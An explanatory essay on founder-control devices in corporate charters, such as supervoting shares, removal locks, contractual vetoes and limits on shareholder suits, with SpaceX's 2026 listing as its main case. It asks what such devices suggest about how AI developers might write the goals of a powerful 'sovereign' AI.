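# Founder control in corporate charters and what it suggests about how AI builders would write an AI's goals

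## What is a founder-control provision, and why might it bear on an AI's goals?

A founder-control provision is any term in a company's charter, bylaws or contracts that gives its founders more power over the company than their ownership would. It usually creates a class of shares with extra votes, which lets founders sell most of a company to investors and still decide who runs it. Founder-led technology companies now commonly adopt such terms when they go public, and some of the people who hold these votes also run the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Elon Musk controls roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which makes rockets and develops AI, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 with its seven co-founders holding 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech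 Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The same people have a large say in what their AI systems pursue and whose instructions those systems follow. The way they wrote their companies' rules may therefore offer some clue to how they would write the goals of a very powerful AI. How good a clue it is depends on what these provisions do and why founders want them.

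### Charter, board and votes

A charter is a company's founding legal document, which American lawyers call the certificate of incorporation. It sets the classes of shares, the votes each class carries and the rules for changing the charter. A second document, the bylaws, covers more routine matters such as meetings and officers' titles. Founders and their early backers usually draft the charter. Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, treats it as a contract whose terms the first shareholders can negotiate, at least in theory, and later shareholders accept by buying in.

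Google, Facebook and Anthropic all incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the standard case here, though SpaceX chose Texas. Shareholders in a Delaware company own it but do not run it. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the business or oversees those who do, and in practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect the directors at a yearly meeting, and by default the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Open Casebook points out that a director who runs unopposed, as most do, could therefore win with a single vote. Removal gives shareholders more power than elections do, because holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

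A few decisions need the approval of both the board and the shareholders. These include some major transactions, as Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* explains, and most changes to the charter. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the directors first propose a charter change, and holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it. If the change would damage the rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it separately, which matters a great deal for founders.

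So if most shareholders want to remove a chief executive whom the directors like, they have to elect new directors who will. Presumably the threat of this is usually enough, since directors who can lose their seats have a reason to listen to shareholders.

The default rule for all these votes is one share, one vote, and the usual argument for it is that voting power should match what each voter stands to gain or lose. Lenders, employees and suppliers have fixed claims on a company. Shareholders get whatever remains, so they gain and lose in proportion to what they own. Suppose a founder with a tenth of the shares has the company spend $100 million on a project that only he enjoys. He bears $10 million of the cost and the other shareholders bear $90 million. If votes follow shares, the other shareholders can stop him. Votes are also sold with the shares, so when bad management drives the price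 down, an outsider can buy a majority and replace the board.

Nearly every rule in this chain is only a default, though. The one-vote rule applies "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation", and Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a company to issue shares with full votes, limited votes or none. A charter can even give the board's power to manage the business to someone else. Founders who control the drafting can lawfully change most of the links between owning a company and running it, provided that investors will still buy the shares.

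### Self-entrenchment

Self-entrenchment means using the power to write rules to make one's own position hard to remove. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of a company and serves as its chief executive. Under the default rules, she has ten votes in a hundred, and the holders of the other ninety can elect a board that dismisses her. But before selling those ninety shares, she could add a charter clause that lets only holders of class B shares remove the chief executive, and keep all the class B shares herself. She would still own a tenth of the company, but the other shareholders could not remove her, whichever directors they elected. They could not delete the clause either, because that would take a right away from class B and so require her consent as its only holder.

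A founder who owns 60% of an ordinary company is as secure in the job as one who controls a company with a tenth of the shares. But the majority owner also bears 60% of the losses, and gives up that security by selling the stake. The founder with a tenth is entrenched because they have a majority owner's security with only a small part of the exposure to losses.

SpaceX adopted something close to this in 2026. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, reported for Reuters on an excerpt from the company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares to the public), in which SpaceX told investors that only a vote of class B shareholders could remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk holds around 94% of the class B shares, by Mint's account, so he can't be removed without his own vote. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard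 law professor who studies corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon. Controlling shareholders usually let the board dismiss a chief executive and rely on their power to replace the board. Directors can then dismiss a founder, though the founder can use his votes to replace them afterwards.

Musk had argued a year earlier that he should be removable. Tesla, his car company, has a single class of shares. On an earnings call in July 2025, he asked for enough control to keep the company on a good course but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

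### Goal-writing and sovereign AI

Writing an AI's goals means deciding what it should pursue, whom it should obey and who may change either. Developers already do this in a modest way when they train a chatbot to follow its operator's instructions and refuse certain requests. If an AI were powerful enough to reshape economies or governments, these choices would also affect people who never use it.

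An AI may not end up with the goal its builders write down. Alignment, the task of making an AI's values match human values, is unsolved. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives the stock example of a superintelligent AI that is told to maximise paperclip production and converts much of the universe into paperclips. It also raises the possibility of an AI that develops goals nobody gave it. The comparison with charters therefore assumes some success at alignment, because the goals founders would write matter only to the extent that the AI adopts them.

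The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated an AI that carries out orders from one that acts on a standing mandate. He called the order-taker a genie. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of the book, quotes his description: the system takes a high-level command, carries it out, then "pauses to await the next command". A sovereign AI acts on its own goals across the world without waiting for orders, and those goals may reach far into the future, as Pablo, in *Sovereign AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it. (Governments also use "sovereign AI" for systems that a country runs on its own computers under its own laws, which is a separate matter.)

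With an order-taking AI, power belongs to whoever may give the orders, and a new person can take over that role much as a new chief executive takes over a company. A sovereign AI may take no further orders. It goes on pursuing the goals its writers gave it at the start, and people who had no part in writing those goals get a say later only if the writers gave them one, whereas a company's shareholders at least have an annual meeting.

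### The inference and its rival

Founders who wrote an institution's rules often kept control of the institution, so people building an AI may write its goals in a way that lets them keep control of it.

Some of this is persuasive on its face. In several cases the people are the same. Whitehead, a fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, observed in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* (May 2026) that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used custom-made rules in place of ordinary corporate governance. Whitehead thought this left a technology that affects all of humanity dependent on "a few founders' good intentions". The decisions are also alike, because a charter settles what a company is for, who gives the orders and who can amend the document, and writing an AI's goals settles much the same things for the AI. In both cases, the writers decide before most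 of the people affected are involved.

The inference from charters to AI goals is weakest where the charter is a bargain. Investors can refuse to buy, or offer a lower price, when founders ask for too much, and courts will hear at least some of the resulting disputes. An AI's goals have no investors. Customers, employees and governments may have some leverage, but none of them receives the formal disclosure that investors do. Founders with no investors to satisfy might therefore take more control than any charter has given them. But if founders wanted control because they feared investors, they would not have that reason to seek it over an AI. Which prediction is more plausible depends on why founders wanted control in the first place.

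On the rival reading, founders wanted control in order to protect a purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company can lose its purpose without such protection, a process they called amoral drift, which the Harvard Law Review chapter sets out. Imagine a company that could raise its profits by burning dirtier fuel, and whose shareholders would mostly prefer that it did not. A bidder who plans to switch fuels offers a good price for the shares. Each small shareholder realises that their own shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who foresee this and want to keep their seats switch fuels before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, which leads them to make similar choices even when no bid is likely.

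Hart and Zingales suggest ways for a founder to keep a company clean, including shares with unequal votes and a board built like that of a charitable foundation. Both take power away from shareholders. In their account, the takeover threat that is supposed to keep managers honest under one share, one vote erodes the company's purpose.

Anthropic's founders make this argument about themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the company's IPO filing described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge counts against a simple money motive, though a person can give away a fortune and still like being in charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised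 on the first day of trading that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic also warned investors that the co-founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Such warnings are routine in a prospectus, so this one is little evidence about motive either way.

Even if amoral drift is a real danger, protecting a board from shareholders may not prevent it. The Harvard Law Review chapter itself points out that such a board still has to deal with employees and suppliers who stand to share in the profits. At OpenAI in 2023, those groups forced the return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, days after the nonprofit board had fired him.

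The extra votes alone don't show whether a founder wants to keep the job or guard a mission, since either motive would lead him to ask for them. The rest of the charter is more useful, because it sets out whether anybody can remove him if he abandons the stated purpose, and whether his power ends when he leaves or sells his shares. A founder who cares mainly about the purpose should be fairly willing to accept such limits, so fighting them is some evidence that he wants to keep the job. But a founder may also sincerely believe that the mission is safe only in his own hands, and he will write the same charter as someone who just wants to stay. He is probably the most worrying person to write an AI's goals, because no appeal to the mission would persuade him to give up control.

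### The evidence

Most of the available evidence comes from companies. Charters contain the exact rules but seldom the reasons for them, which appear in securities filings. These include the prospectus that a company files before it sells shares to the public, and the proxy statement, which Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 212* describes as the disclosure that listed companies must send to shareholders before they vote. Lawyers write these filings with lawsuits in mind, so the terms deserve more trust than the explanations. Court cases also record how founders behaved when someone challenged them. For instance, a Delaware court struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had given Musk, and the state's supreme court later restored it. Researchers can also estimate what founder control costs or earns the other shareholders by comparing the valuations of founder-controlled companies with those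 of other companies. However, share prices are poor evidence of whether a company kept to its purpose.

This evidence bears on AI goals only indirectly. Nobody has built a sovereign AI, so nobody has yet had to write goals for one. The company documents show what certain people wrote when they controlled the drafting, needed other people's money and could expect a judge to read the result.

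## How do charters keep founders in control?

Founders keep control mainly through shares that carry extra votes. Other devices address threats that extra votes don't remove, such as directors who turn against the founder or a shareholder who sues. SpaceX adopted most of these devices before it listed in June 2026, and its filings contain enough numbers to work out how they combine.

### Supervoting shares

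A company with dual-class shares has two or more classes of stock that carry different numbers of votes per share. The public usually buys shares with one vote each, while founders and other early holders keep supervoting shares, which commonly carry ten votes each. Both classes normally receive the same dividends, so they differ almost entirely in voting power.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of the company, all of it in shares with k votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. For every ke votes the founder casts, the others can cast 1 − e, so the founder's share of the vote is

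ke / (ke + 1 − e)

Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of the company in shares with k votes each, and all other shares have one vote each. The founder has a majority of the votes when ke > 1 − e, or e > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of the company. With twenty, it is about 4.8%.

The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the ownership. It is a rough measure of how far a founder can make decisions whose costs fall on other people. For ten-vote shares, the formula gives these results:

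| Founder owns | Founder's share of votes | Wedge, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 |
| 9.1% | 50.0% | 40.9 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 |
| 24% | 75.9% | 51.9 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |

The gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the company is widest when the founder owns 1/(√k + 1) of the company, where k is the number of votes each founder share carries and other shares carry one. For ten-vote shares, that is about 24%. If shares convert to one vote each when sold, a founder who owns half of the company can sell half of that stake, halving their exposure to losses, while their share of the vote falls only 14 points, from 91% to 77%.

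Supervoting shares usually turn into one-vote shares when the holder sells them. This prevents anyone from buying the extra votes, but it also gives the remaining supervoting holders a larger share of the votes. Suppose two founders each own 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes per share, and the public owns the other 80, with one vote per share. Each founder has 100 of the 280 votes, or 35.7%, so the other shareholders together can outvote either of them. If one founder sells, her shares drop to one vote each, and the other founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, a majority he gained without buying any shares. Early employees and venture funds generally sell in the years after a listing, so a founder who keeps his shares can expect his percentage of the votes to rise for this reason alone.

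### Non-voting shares and fixed percentages

A founder who never sells can still lose voting power, because companies issue new shares to pay staff and to buy other businesses. Issuing non-voting shares prevents this. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares, everyone else holds one-vote shares, and the company doubles its share count to buy a competitor. If the new shares carry one vote each, the founder's share of the vote falls from 52.6% to 34.5%. If they carry none, the founder keeps 52.6% of the vote while owning only 5% of the company. Google and Facebook both planned non-voting shares when their founders faced this dilution.

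A charter can also fix the founders' percentage of the votes directly, by creating a special share that always carries a set fraction, such as half. The data-analysis company Palantir listed in 2020 with a share of this type, which keeps its three founders' votes at just under half as long as they hold a minimum number of shares between them. To hold half the votes with supervoting shares, a founder who owns a fraction e of the company needs (1 − e)/e votes per share, which is 9 for someone who owns a tenth of the company, 49 for someone who owns 2% and 99 for someone who owns 1%. A fixed percentage therefore works like a supervoting share whose multiple rises each time the founder sells or the company issues stock. A founder who sells enough ordinary supervoting shares eventually loses control, whereas a founder with a fixed percentage loses it only if the charter includes some other condition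 that ends it.

### Electing directors, vetoes and removal locks

Some charters let one class of shares elect a set number of directors, and other shareholders have no vote on those seats. If the class elects most of the board, a founder who holds most of its shares can choose most of the directors, even if the class is small and the other shareholders could outvote him on everything else.

A consent right, or veto, requires the company to get a particular holder's approval before it takes certain actions. Founders typically ask for vetoes over mergers, charter changes and new issues of supervoting shares. A veto gives less control than a voting majority because its holder can only block actions, but it can last longer because it need not depend on how many votes the founder still has.

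A removal lock lets a founder veto his own dismissal. It protects even a founder who chooses the board, because directors have legal duties to the company regardless of who elected them, and they can act before the founder replaces them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without warning. If a controlling founder had no removal lock, directors could do the same and state their reasons in public, leaving him to explain why he was reinstating himself.

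### Vetoes by contract and the Moelis ruling

When a founder's veto is in the charter, investors can read it before they buy shares, and shareholders must vote to add one later. A contract between the company and its founder needs only the board's agreement, and shareholders cannot cancel it. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, in 2014, just before it listed. The board had to get his approval in advance for eighteen kinds of decision, including the annual budget, dividends and the appointment or removal of senior officers.

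A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, ruled for the fund on most points. Section 141(a) of Delaware's company law lets only the statute or the charter take power away from the board. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that a contract is neither, so an agreement that gives the founder a say over nearly everything the board does breaks the statute, even if the board signed it willingly. He accepted that a lender may forbid a borrower to take on more debt, because the purpose of that contract is the loan, whereas the purpose of the Moelis agreement was to settle who ran the company. He also observed that Ken Moelis could have had most of the same powers lawfully if the charter had attached them to a special class of stock, so the ruling restricted how founders can obtain vetoes much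 more than what those vetoes can cover.

Putting control terms in the charter matters because informed investors must accept them when they buy shares, or shareholders must approve them by vote. Within months, however, Delaware's legislature removed the need to use the charter. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, allows a company to agree by contract with current or future shareholders to limit its own actions or seek their approval first. The company must receive something in return, but the board decides how much is enough. The contract cannot include terms that would be unlawful in a charter, and directors still owe their usual duties when they agree to it.

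In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court also overturned the Moelis ruling because the fund had sued too late. Under current law, the founder of a Delaware company can obtain broad vetoes by private agreement, even after public investors have bought shares.

### Limits on shareholder lawsuits

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sue him. A director or controlling shareholder who enriches himself at the company's expense breaches a duty to it, but the company is unlikely to sue the person who runs it. The law therefore allows a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. In a class action, one investor sues for many who suffered the same loss, which makes it worthwhile to bring claims too small to pursue one by one.

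Neither kind of suit requires a large stake under the traditional rules. The shareholder who challenged Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla owned nine shares when he sued. Companies can make such suits harder by setting a minimum holding, choosing the court, sending disputes to private arbitrators or banning class actions. These limits matter most at a company with a large wedge, because shareholders there have little other recourse.

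### The SpaceX votes

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after the Delaware court struck down Musk's pay at Tesla. It took over xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, so its charter now determines who controls the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the terms on which it sold shares that June. Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX could also issue a third class with no votes. When the sale closed, SpaceX (2026) announced that it had sold 638,888,888 Class A shares, including all the extra shares that its underwriters had an option to buy.

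The table uses the filing's share counts for 31 March 2026 and adds the new shares in the right-hand column. The percentages before the offering and both ownership figures are calculated from those counts.

| | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 6.82 billion | 7.46 billion |
| Class B shares | 5.70 billion | 5.70 billion |
| Class B's share of the votes | 89.3% | 88.4% |
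| Musk's share of the votes | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Musk's share of the ownership | 48.5% | 46.1% |
| Musk's wedge, in percentage points | 34.7 | 36.2 |

SpaceX sold about $86 billion of stock at $135 a share, which reduced Musk's share of the vote by less than one percentage point. The vote formula would give a holder of 46.1% of the stock nearly 90% of the votes. Musk has less because 849 million of his shares are Class A and other people hold some of the Class B shares.

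Other published figures for Musk's share of the votes are slightly higher. SpaceX also gave 85.1% before the offering and 84.4% after it, counting 350 million shares that Musk could buy by exercising options. SpaceX's European document, *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, leaves out the options and gives 84.3% before and 83.6% after.

The gap between 83.2% and 84.3% seems to come mostly from conversions. Between 31 March and 11 May, holders converted 86.3 million Class B shares into Class A, removing about 776 million votes. If none of these shares was Musk's, the conversions raised his share of the vote by about one percentage point, slightly more than the offering then took away. Class B shares also keep their ten votes if Musk buys them, an exception in his favour that Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) pointed out. The company may issue new Class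 B shares only to Musk, his family and certain connected entities, so no rival can build up a block.

Musk can also vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned, which carry about a fifth of all the votes in SpaceX. One billion of them become his outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market values and on data centres off Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

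### What only Class B can do

Musk's 82% of the voting power would decide almost any ordinary vote, but Class B holders also have powers that don't depend on that total. Voting as a separate class, they elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, which makes five on a board of eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. They can remove those directors in writing at any time, without giving a reason, holding a meeting or notifying other shareholders. They can also veto certain mergers and any charter change that affects their class.

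The same set of provisions protects Musk from being removed from his posts, including his seat on the board. As SpaceX summarised it, the clause has no exception for misconduct or for a chief executive who can no longer do the job.

These powers would survive very large sales of Musk's shares, which makes them more durable than his ten votes per share. If he sold every share he has already earned, which he could begin to do about a year after the listing, those shares would become Class A. He would be left with his 1.3 billion unearned shares, about 10% of the company. They would carry only around 45% of all votes, but they would make up nearly three-quarters of the remaining Class B, since other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the end of March. He could still choose most of the board, and nobody could dismiss him without his consent. His claim to the unearned shares depends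 on his staying employed at SpaceX, and he would hold the votes that decide whether he stays as chief executive. This is an extreme case, since sales on that scale would presumably ruin the share price.

SpaceX's charter also opts out of the separate class votes that Texas law, like Delaware's, ordinarily provides, but keeps one for Class B. Class A holders would therefore get no separate vote on, for example, a proposal to create a new class that ranks above theirs.

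### A controlled company

Nasdaq calls a listed company a controlled company if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. The exemption makes some sense, because directors may not be very independent if a controlling shareholder can replace them at will. But it also removes the people best placed to object when the controlling shareholder does business with the company.

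SpaceX plans to use the exemption. Its pay and nominations committee will start with three members, two of whom the company counts as independent. Its audit committee, which checks the accounts, must still meet the independence rules. SpaceX also warned investors that Musk may compete with the company, and that he and his affiliates may take business opportunities elsewhere without offering them to SpaceX first. SpaceX already works with Tesla on several projects. So investors are relying on Musk to deal fairly between his companies, with fewer independent directors than usual to check that he does.

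### Suing SpaceX

A shareholder, or a group acting together, needs 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to bring a derivative suit. Texas has allowed listed companies to set such a threshold since 2025, and a federal judge has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company. Texas law also presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and in the company's interest. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, relayed the law professor Ann Lipton's point that a plaintiff has to show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Many suits against founders allege something less blatant, such as an unfair price in a deal between two of the founder's companies.

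The bylaws also require shareholders to bring nearly all disputes with the company, including claims under federal securities law, in the Texas Business Court, a state court. If another court has the case and refuses to send it there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders give up jury trials and cannot join their claims unless the company agrees. An arbitration panel can order a shareholder to pay the company's legal fees if it finds the claim frivolous.

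The order of these steps means that federal fraud claims probably end in arbitration. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main law against securities fraud, so a federal judge could hardly transfer one to a state court. Fortune (2026) reported a letter in which fund officials wrote that, to their knowledge, no major American company had gone public with mandatory arbitration before. The Securities and Exchange Commission had only recently allowed it. SpaceX acknowledged that a court might refuse to enforce some of the rules.

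To put a proposal to a shareholder meeting, other than a director nomination, shareholders must also have held 3% of the voting shares for six months. They must then seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so none of them can meet this requirement without asking Musk for his support.

### The objections and the company's reasons

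The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board, objected to almost all of this three days before trading began. The Council represents American pension funds, endowments and similar investors with about $5.2 trillion in assets. It accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but objected on grounds of accountability. It asked for a single class of shares or, failing that, for the extra votes to end within seven years unless each class voted to keep them. It also asked for a board that was at least two-thirds independent, fully independent committees, no mandatory arbitration or ban on class actions, and none of the 3% rules. To meet the threshold for a derivative suit, the Council's members would have to put about 1% of their assets into SpaceX stock.

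The Council also objected to how soon insiders could sell their shares. American law gives buyers a strong claim if a company's offering documents contain a material misstatement, but only if they can trace their shares to that offering. Insiders usually agree not to sell for 180 days, so until then every share on the market comes from the offering. SpaceX let some insiders sell after its first quarterly results as a listed company, and more of them if the price had risen by at least 30%. Once older shares mix with the new ones, buyers can no longer show which kind they bought, so they lose the claim. The Council expected this to happen within two or three months. SpaceX may have had ordinary market reasons for releasing shares gradually, and Musk's own shares stayed locked for 366 days, so this is weaker evidence of a wish for control than the removal lock.

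Bebchuk objects to the removal lock itself, as Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* also reported. At SpaceX, the lock adds little to Musk's power in normal times, because he can already replace most of the directors with a signature. It matters in the hours or days before he does so, and it would matter if he sold enough shares to lose his overall majority. His votes already protect the company's direction from outsiders, so the lock mainly protects him from directors he chose himself.

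SpaceX argued that its takeover defences discourage coercive tactics and inadequate bids. A would-be buyer has to negotiate with the board first, which the company expects will get it better terms. It also said that its forum rules would make the application of Texas law more consistent, and that limiting the personal liability of directors and officers helps it recruit them.

The standard argument about takeovers is reasonable for many companies but fits SpaceX badly. No hostile bid can succeed while Musk holds 82% of the votes, because a bidder would have to buy him out, so the defences would matter only after he had sold much of his stake. The argument for consistency is stronger, since one specialised court would probably produce steadier rulings than several. But it supports only the choice of a court and doesn't explain why shareholders should lose the right to sue together.

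The company's purpose offers a better case for the removal lock. SpaceX wants to settle Mars, which may take decades and earn nothing for most of that time, and it told investors that it is highly dependent on Musk's leadership. Someone who bought shares because of the Mars plan might welcome a clause that stops an anxious board from replacing him. But the clause doesn't oblige him to stay or to keep pursuing Mars, and Class A holders could not remove him if he lost interest.

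Investors bought the whole offering on these terms. They may have judged that Musk was worth the loss of rights, or expected other buyers to take the shares if they refused. Either way, SpaceX did not have to give up the removal lock or the 3% threshold to sell its stock, even though the sale was one of the largest ever and the Council had objected to both provisions in writing.

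## Does the record support founders' case for keeping control?

SpaceX defended its terms mostly as protection against unwanted takeovers. Google's founders made a much fuller argument to investors in 2004, when they sold shares to the public and kept ten-vote shares for themselves. Economists have since compared several decades of founder-controlled companies with ordinary ones, so parts of that argument can be checked.

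### The founders' argument

Writing for himself and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, Larry Page argued in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the company's prospectus, that listed companies often sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet the market's quarterly expectations. He said Google would make riskier bets, such as a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars over the long term. The ten-vote shares would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence the company in the meantime. Buyers would share fully in the profits but have little say. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would hold 37.6% of the votes, and Page told buyers that this control would probably grow as other holders sold.

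A founder may also know things that shareholders don't. Suppose he is confident that a project will pay off in six years, while shareholders see only six years of spending. They may accept a low takeover bid or elect directors who cancel the project, and a founder who expects this may choose projects with quick, visible results instead. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long*, expect the problem to be worst at young companies, where outsiders know least about the quality of the investments. Page and Brin's example was Android, Google's phone software. In a letter that Associated Press (2012) excerpted, they wrote that Android took more than three years to ship its first handset and another three to reach critical mass.

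Page added that employees would work with more confidence at a stable company. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, describes an economic model that supports this claim. In the model, employees are more willing to learn skills that are useful under only one strategy if they expect the person in charge to stick to it.

All of this assumes that the founder is right. Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects visionaries with good judgment also protects those with bad judgment. Page conceded that the long-term focus might be the wrong strategy, and that academic studies disagreed about whether dual-class shares hurt the share price. He cited newspapers as his precedent, because families with extra votes had kept The New York Times, The Washington Post and Dow Jones committed to serious news. But the extra votes protected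 the newspapers from outsiders only as long as the families wanted to keep them, and two of the families later sold. Dow Jones went to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007 and The Washington Post to Jeff Bezos in 2013.

### Who pays for a founder's mistakes

The case against founder control starts with the losses other shareholders take when the founder is wrong. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) observe in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* that insiders with many more votes than shares bear less of the financial consequences of their decisions and can more easily block any change of control that would threaten their jobs.

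A simple test captures the first of these points. Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of a company. Keeping him in control costs the company L in value, but control is worth B to him personally. B might include a high salary, prestige or the chance to pursue a project he loves. He bears eL of the loss through his own shares, so he gains from entrenchment when

B > eL

The shareholders as a group, including the founder, gain only when B > L. If B is between eL and L, the founder gains from keeping control even though the group loses.

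For example, if the company loses 10 and the founder owns 20% of it, he bears 2. If control is worth 3 to him, he comes out 1 ahead and the other shareholders lose 8. He may value control because he loves the work, so this can happen without greed or dishonesty.

The test leaves out votes because they affect only whether the founder gets his way. If every share carried one vote, the holders of the other 80% could overrule him, but if only his shares carried ten votes each, he would have 71% of the vote.

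A founder with strong control can still bear a large share of the company's losses. Adams and Ferreira put Musk's stake in SpaceX at about 42%, below the 46% that the company's share counts give. He would therefore bear at least 4.2 of a loss of 10, and would accept that loss to keep control only if control were worth more to him than his share of it. But if he kept only his unearned shares, about 10% of the company, he would bear 1 and could still choose most of the board.

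The same reasoning can favour extra votes, though. Suppose a company could gain 10 from a new project but must sell voting shares to pay for it, which would end the founder's control. His 20% stake earns him roughly 2 from the project. If control is worth 3 to him, he will turn the project down, and the other shareholders will miss a gain of about 8. If the company can sell non-voting shares instead, he has no reason to refuse. Banerjee and Masulis (2017) argue along these lines that dual-class shares can solve a conflict between a controlling shareholder and the other shareholders. However, this argument assumes that the founder will put his own control ahead of the company.

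### Paying for control at listing

Defenders of dual-class shares reply with the free-contracting defence, which holds that the founder pays for control because investors know what they are buying. Suppose a founder owns all of a company that would be worth 100 with equal votes and 90 if he stayed in control. He sells 80% of it and keeps control. Buyers who expect the loss pay 72 for their shares rather than 80, so he loses 8 on the sale and 2 on the shares he keeps. Because he bears the full loss of 10, he will ask for control only if it is worth more than that to him, in which case nobody is worse off.

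Some evidence fits the founders' case. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter studied 2,622 American companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, of which 253 had dual-class shares. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, the dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings at listing and in each of the next five years, but their shares did not later earn unusually low returns. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter concluded that insiders paid for their control once, when they sold shares.

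The defence fails for a midstream change, when the founder alters the voting rules after investors have bought. Suppose the same founder sells his 80% with equal votes and receives 80. He then changes the rules to entrench himself, and the company's value falls from 100 to 90. The other shareholders' stake is now worth 72, so they have lost 8 without compensation. The founder has lost only 2 on his remaining shares, so he gains if control is worth more than 2 to him.

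After many companies changed their shareholders' voting rights in the 1980s, American stock exchanges agreed in 1994 that a company could list with unequal votes but could not later reduce the voting rights of existing shareholders. A company can follow that rule and still strengthen its founders' position. In 2012, Google's shareholders approved a stock split that created a non-voting class, in a ballot that counted Page and Brin's ten-vote shares. No existing share lost its vote, but Google could now pay staff in non-voting stock, and the founders could sell non-voting stock of their own, without weakening their control. Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* justified the plan with the same reason given in 2004, that it would leave the company free to focus on the long term. Ten years after the listing, Fortune (2014) described Google as still the founders' company, both on paper and in practice.

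Moortgat and colleagues (2025) studied Belgium, where dual-class companies made up half of the stock market's value in 1930. The Brussels exchange tried to shame these companies by printing one asterisk beside those that had unequal votes from the start and two beside those that had adopted them later. Parliament abolished such structures in 1934. According to Adams and Ferreira, the late adopters' share prices fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when parliament abolished unequal votes. The early adopters' prices did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly after the abolition. One would expect this pattern if investors had accepted the terms they bought under and disliked the ones that came later. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not allow for the way share prices tend to move together on the day of a political event.

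Even at listing, the free-contracting defence holds only if buyers can predict how a founder will behave ten or twenty years later, and a founder's position can change a great deal in that time. The defence also applies only to people who buy shares. A founder's use of control may also affect customers, employees and the public, who are not compensated by a lower share price.

### Company value and conduct

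Most studies of company value use Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A high q means investors value the company at much more than it has spent on its assets.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) covers American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders (directors and officers) held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the ownership on average. Company value rose with insiders' share of the ownership and fell with their share of the votes. The cost-bearing test predicts both results, because insiders who own more bear more of any loss, and insiders with more votes are harder to stop.

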